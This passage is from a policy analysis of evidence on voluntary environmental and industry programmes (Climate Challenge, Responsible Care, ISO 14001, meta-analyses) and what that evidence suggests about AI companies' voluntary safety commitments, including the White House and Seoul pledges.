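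In every case, something else was pushing firms in the same direction, such as a coming law, a tax or a change in public attitudes. Firms also tended to do the easiest part of what the government asked. British companies appointed women to part-time board seats much faster than to executive jobs, and AI companies were more willing to describe what their models could do than to publish tests for severe risks.

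### What happens across many programmes

Researchers have also reviewed evidence from many more programmes, mostly on pollution and energy. For the 2007 book *Reality Check*, Morgenstern and Pizer commissioned case studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their summary, Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, reports effects ranging from zero to 28 per cent. The highest figure is for the 33/50 Program, but later studies disagree about whether joining it had any effect. The energy programmes all had effects below 10 per cent, typically near 5.

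The German case shows that an industry can keep a promise without improving any faster than before. In 1995 German industry promised to cut its fuel consumption by up to 20 per cent by 2005, and by 2000 it had already fulfilled most of its commitments. But in cement, the only industry with records long enough to compare, fuel efficiency improved at about the same yearly rate as over the previous two decades.

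Stronger incentives made little difference to what each participant did. Studies of the Danish agreements that gave firms a lower carbon tax estimated the resulting reductions at 2 to 8 per cent. Climate Wise, an American programme that offered mainly advice, had little or no effect on fuel use, and any effect on electricity use disappeared within two years.

Incentives had a much larger effect on how many firms joined. Britain's 2001 climate agreements, which were tied to an energy tax, covered nearly all eligible sites and 44 per cent of industrial emissions. If they had the typical 5 per cent effect on participants, they cut total industrial emissions by about 2.2 per cent. A programme with the same effect but a tenth of the coverage would have cut them by only 0.2 per cent. Morgenstern and Pizer find it hard to argue for voluntary programmes where a government wants major changes in behaviour.

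*The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* supports the low estimates. It uses confidential census records to compare manufacturers that joined Climate Wise or a federal scheme for reporting greenhouse gases with similar firms that did not. Participation changed spending on fuel and electricity by at most 10 per cent, and probably by less than 5.

Coglianese and Borck (2009), in *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, distinguished participation from average effect. Coglianese and Nash later used the same distinction and set aside any influence on firms that don't join, because they consider it weak. Setting it aside is reasonable for a little-known programme with a membership list, but less so for a public request to a whole industry. In Britain, for example, smaller companies without a target also added women to their boards faster than before.

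Voluntary programmes can face a trade-off between participation and average effect. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox", in which the programmes that offer the greatest benefits attract the fewest members because governments make them hard to enter. The EPA's Performance Track, which offered lighter regulation, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that might have joined. The agency's inspector general found that some members had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector, even though the programme was hard to enter.

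### Whether stricter programmes work better

Darnall and Sides (2008) statistically combined the results of separate studies in a meta-analysis, *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*. They found that participants had on average improved no more than non-participants. The results were particularly poor in programmes that let firms monitor themselves.

A larger and more recent analysis, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), is more encouraging about well-run programmes. It combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that whether participants' environmental performance improved depended on how rigorous the programme's rules and oversight were. Participants in the more rigorous programmes also did better financially.

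Some of that advantage may be a selection effect. *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?* (Tashman, Flankova and colleagues, 2021), an earlier meta-analysis of 127 studies, found that strict programmes encouraged highly visible and profitable firms to join. Such firms can afford to improve and have a reputation to protect, so they might have improved without the programme. A meta-analysis cannot correct for this bias if the studies it combines did not.

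The evidence on ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's environmental impact, suggests that both explanations are partly right. Outside certifiers can confirm that a company meets the standard. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which covers thousands of American factories, found that companies with better records were more likely to adopt the standard and that adopting it led them to improve further. The gains may still be small, since Coglianese and Nash cite another study in which certified facilities spent only one week less out of compliance with the law than other facilities did.

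Reviews outside environmental policy are no more favourable. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* (Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 studies of seven food partnerships in four countries, including Britain's Responsibility Deal. Evidence from the six studies that measured sodium in products was mixed, which the reviewers define as mostly insignificant or contradictory results. The search ended in November 2020, so it missed the final results of the British sugar programme.

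Voluntary agreements can have benefits that these measurements miss. *Voluntary agreements between government and business* (Bryden, 2013) reviewed 47 studies and found that agreements may improve relations between the two sides and help them agree on targets and share data. Governments can also use the experience when they write later laws, as the EU did with its monitoring of car emissions.

### Early and late joiners among the electric utilities

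The average effect of a programme can be near zero even when one group of firms changed and another did not. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) looked for such a split in Climate Challenge, a programme that asked American electric utilities to limit their greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000.

Climate Challenge was only partly a government call. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced that the country would return its emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and it was considering tradable permits. The utilities' trade association helped create a voluntary alternative and negotiated the terms with the Department of Energy. The department said on its website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

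Each utility then signed its own agreement, chose its own target and reported its progress every year. It paid no penalty for missing the target and could leave at any time. By 2000 the department had 124 agreements, covering companies that produced about 60 per cent of utility-generated electricity in 1990.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. They counted 62 as early joiners, those that signed at a March 1995 ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore. Another 21 signed between late 1995 and 1998, and 49 never did.

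Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out. They then tested whether those probabilities predicted the utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000, allowing for factors such as its fuel and the age of its plants.

The early joiners were under more pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to be among the largest sellers in their state and to belong to the trade association. They had already invested more in pollution controls, so a programme that recorded past efforts suited them. The late joiners had invested even less than the utilities that never signed.

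Early joiners had significantly lower emissions than non-participants, but late joiners and participants as a whole did not. Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the late joiners' behaviour symbolic cooperation, meaning that they signed without improving.

They suggest several reasons why a company might do this. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Signing was an easy way to avoid that kind of publicity. In October 1996 the department announced that participants' pledges amounted to 45 per cent of the cuts the United States had promised internationally. A company that signed after that could assume the programme would look successful without its help.

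The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The estimate implies that a utility with average emissions would have cut them by about 70 per cent by 2000 if it joined early. That is implausible for companies that generated, on average, 78 per cent of their electricity from fossil fuels. The second stage also compares emission levels during the programme without subtracting each utility's level from before it began, so the estimate may reflect early joiners having been cleaner from the start, as their earlier investment suggests.

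### Whether AI signatories show the same pattern

The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments in 2023 later scored much higher than the eight that signed in September. They resemble the early utilities in some ways, as they were better known and had negotiated the text. Most went on to join the same industry association.

But the utilities all sold electricity, whereas the two groups of AI companies were in different businesses. Wang and colleagues note that some commitments suited some signatories badly, as when companies that mostly don't develop models promised to guard model weights. The study's scores also measure what companies disclosed, and a large developer of its own models has more to disclose. There is also little sign that the September group was waiting to see what others did, since it signed only seven weeks later, in a second round that the White House had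 arranged.

The Seoul commitments offer a slightly better test, because each company had to produce the same kind of document. Of the original 16 signatories, 13 had no frontier safety framework before the announcement, and seven of those (54 per cent) published one by the deadline. Four companies joined later, and two of them (50 per cent) had published a framework by the end of 2025. Early and late signatories therefore published at similar rates, though the numbers are tiny.

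Differences in the companies' type of business and size are therefore the better explanation for the White House gap. An AI company that signs late could still behave like the utilities that joined late, especially if it signs after journalists have started listing the companies that haven't. To find out, researchers would need to compare companies of the same type, using records of what each did before it signed.

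### When firms keep promises to police themselves

In its early years, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no outside verification or explicit penalties.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the public register of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies and found that members improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, compared similar plants and found that taking part raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

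A company with a poor record has a strong reason to join a programme like this, because membership improves its image whether or not the company changes its behaviour. The same register was open to everyone throughout, so publishing the data was not enough to prevent the problem. Someone also has to use the data and impose consequences for a poor record.

Regulators can influence how firms act on voluntary commitments, but the kind of pressure matters. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The EPA offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. The study examined which of the plants that committed to police themselves later complied better with the law.

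Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or if they had a history of poor compliance.

This result complicates the theory of regulatory threat, in which a stronger threat produces a better deal. A threat may get more firms to sign, but some will sign only so that the regulator leaves them alone. Frequent inspection works differently because it continues after firms sign and also covers their rivals. But the result does not prove that threatening a firm makes it worse at keeping promises, because the plants that volunteered without a threat may already have cared more about compliance.

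The finding suggests that the Trump administration's use of export controls in June 2026 may not secure lasting cooperation from AI companies. A company that agrees to a review to avoid such an action has less reason to cooperate once the threat has passed. The finding also supports steady outside access, like METR's current access at Anthropic, although METR cannot impose fines.

### How far the older evidence applies to AI

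The small number of leading AI developers makes a call for commitments easier to organise. Officials can invite every company to one room, and each can see who else has signed. Refusals are also more visible. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the September accord made the news, while one refusal would go unnoticed in a programme open to 10,000 companies. With so few companies, a single refusal is also more likely to affect whether a law follows, so each company has less reason to free-ride.

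But with so few companies, the results are harder to evaluate. The clearest possible outcome would be for all four signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) to hire an auditor by the accord's deadline, and for Microsoft and Amazon not to. If exactly four of the six companies hired an auditor and signing made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 15 chance that those four were the signatories. Researchers usually want a chance below 1 in 20 before they call a result statistically significant.

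Fast technical change mostly makes it harder for a call to work. The EPA could use 1988 releases to set a target for 1995 because a pound of toluene was the same in both years, but the "current industry frontier" in the White House commitments had no fixed meaning. It is also a more serious weakness for an effect to last only two years, as Climate Wise's did, in an industry where companies may release several new models in a few months.

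One advantage of the faster pace of AI development is that officials can quickly find out whether a company has kept its word, and ask for a better commitment. A carmaker needs years to design a new engine, but an AI company that promises to test its next model may have to do so within weeks.

The difficulty of measuring outcomes is entirely a disadvantage for AI commitments. Evaluators of the older calls could count pounds of chemicals, grams of sugar or women on a board. The gravest harms that AI commitments address have mostly not happened, so there is no yearly total for a successful call to reduce. Outsiders can check whether a company ran a test or hired an auditor, but they can't easily tell whether either prevented harm.

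Companies that choose what to report can also make themselves look better than they are. Coglianese and Nash cite a study of the Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas register, whose participants reported reductions while their emissions were rising. An AI company that decides which safety tests to publish could likewise make itself look safer than it is.

Larger stakes draw heads of government into the talks and make a later law more plausible. They also give careful developers a reason to press careless ones, since an accident at one company could lead to strict rules for all of them. Chemical companies had the same reason after their accidents in the 1980s, but Responsible Care shows that it was not enough.

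The harm itself also works differently. With pollution, a modest cut by the average firm is worth having, whoever makes it. With a catastrophic accident, the least careful developer may matter more than the average. Suppose that five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a sixth has a 10 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

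1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.90) = 14.4 per cent

| Who signs and halves its risk | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 14.4% |
| The five careful developers | 12.2% |
| Only the careless one | 9.7% |

If five of six developers signed and the careless one refused, the call would look like a success but achieve less than if only the careless one had signed. This is also the likelier outcome, because firms that are already careful have the least to lose by signing. Short and Toffel's finding about plants with poor records suggests that even the careless developer's signature would not be enough.

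In the four older cases, no government asked firms to hold back their main product while competitors kept selling theirs, so those cases provide little evidence about a promise to stop developing a dangerous model.
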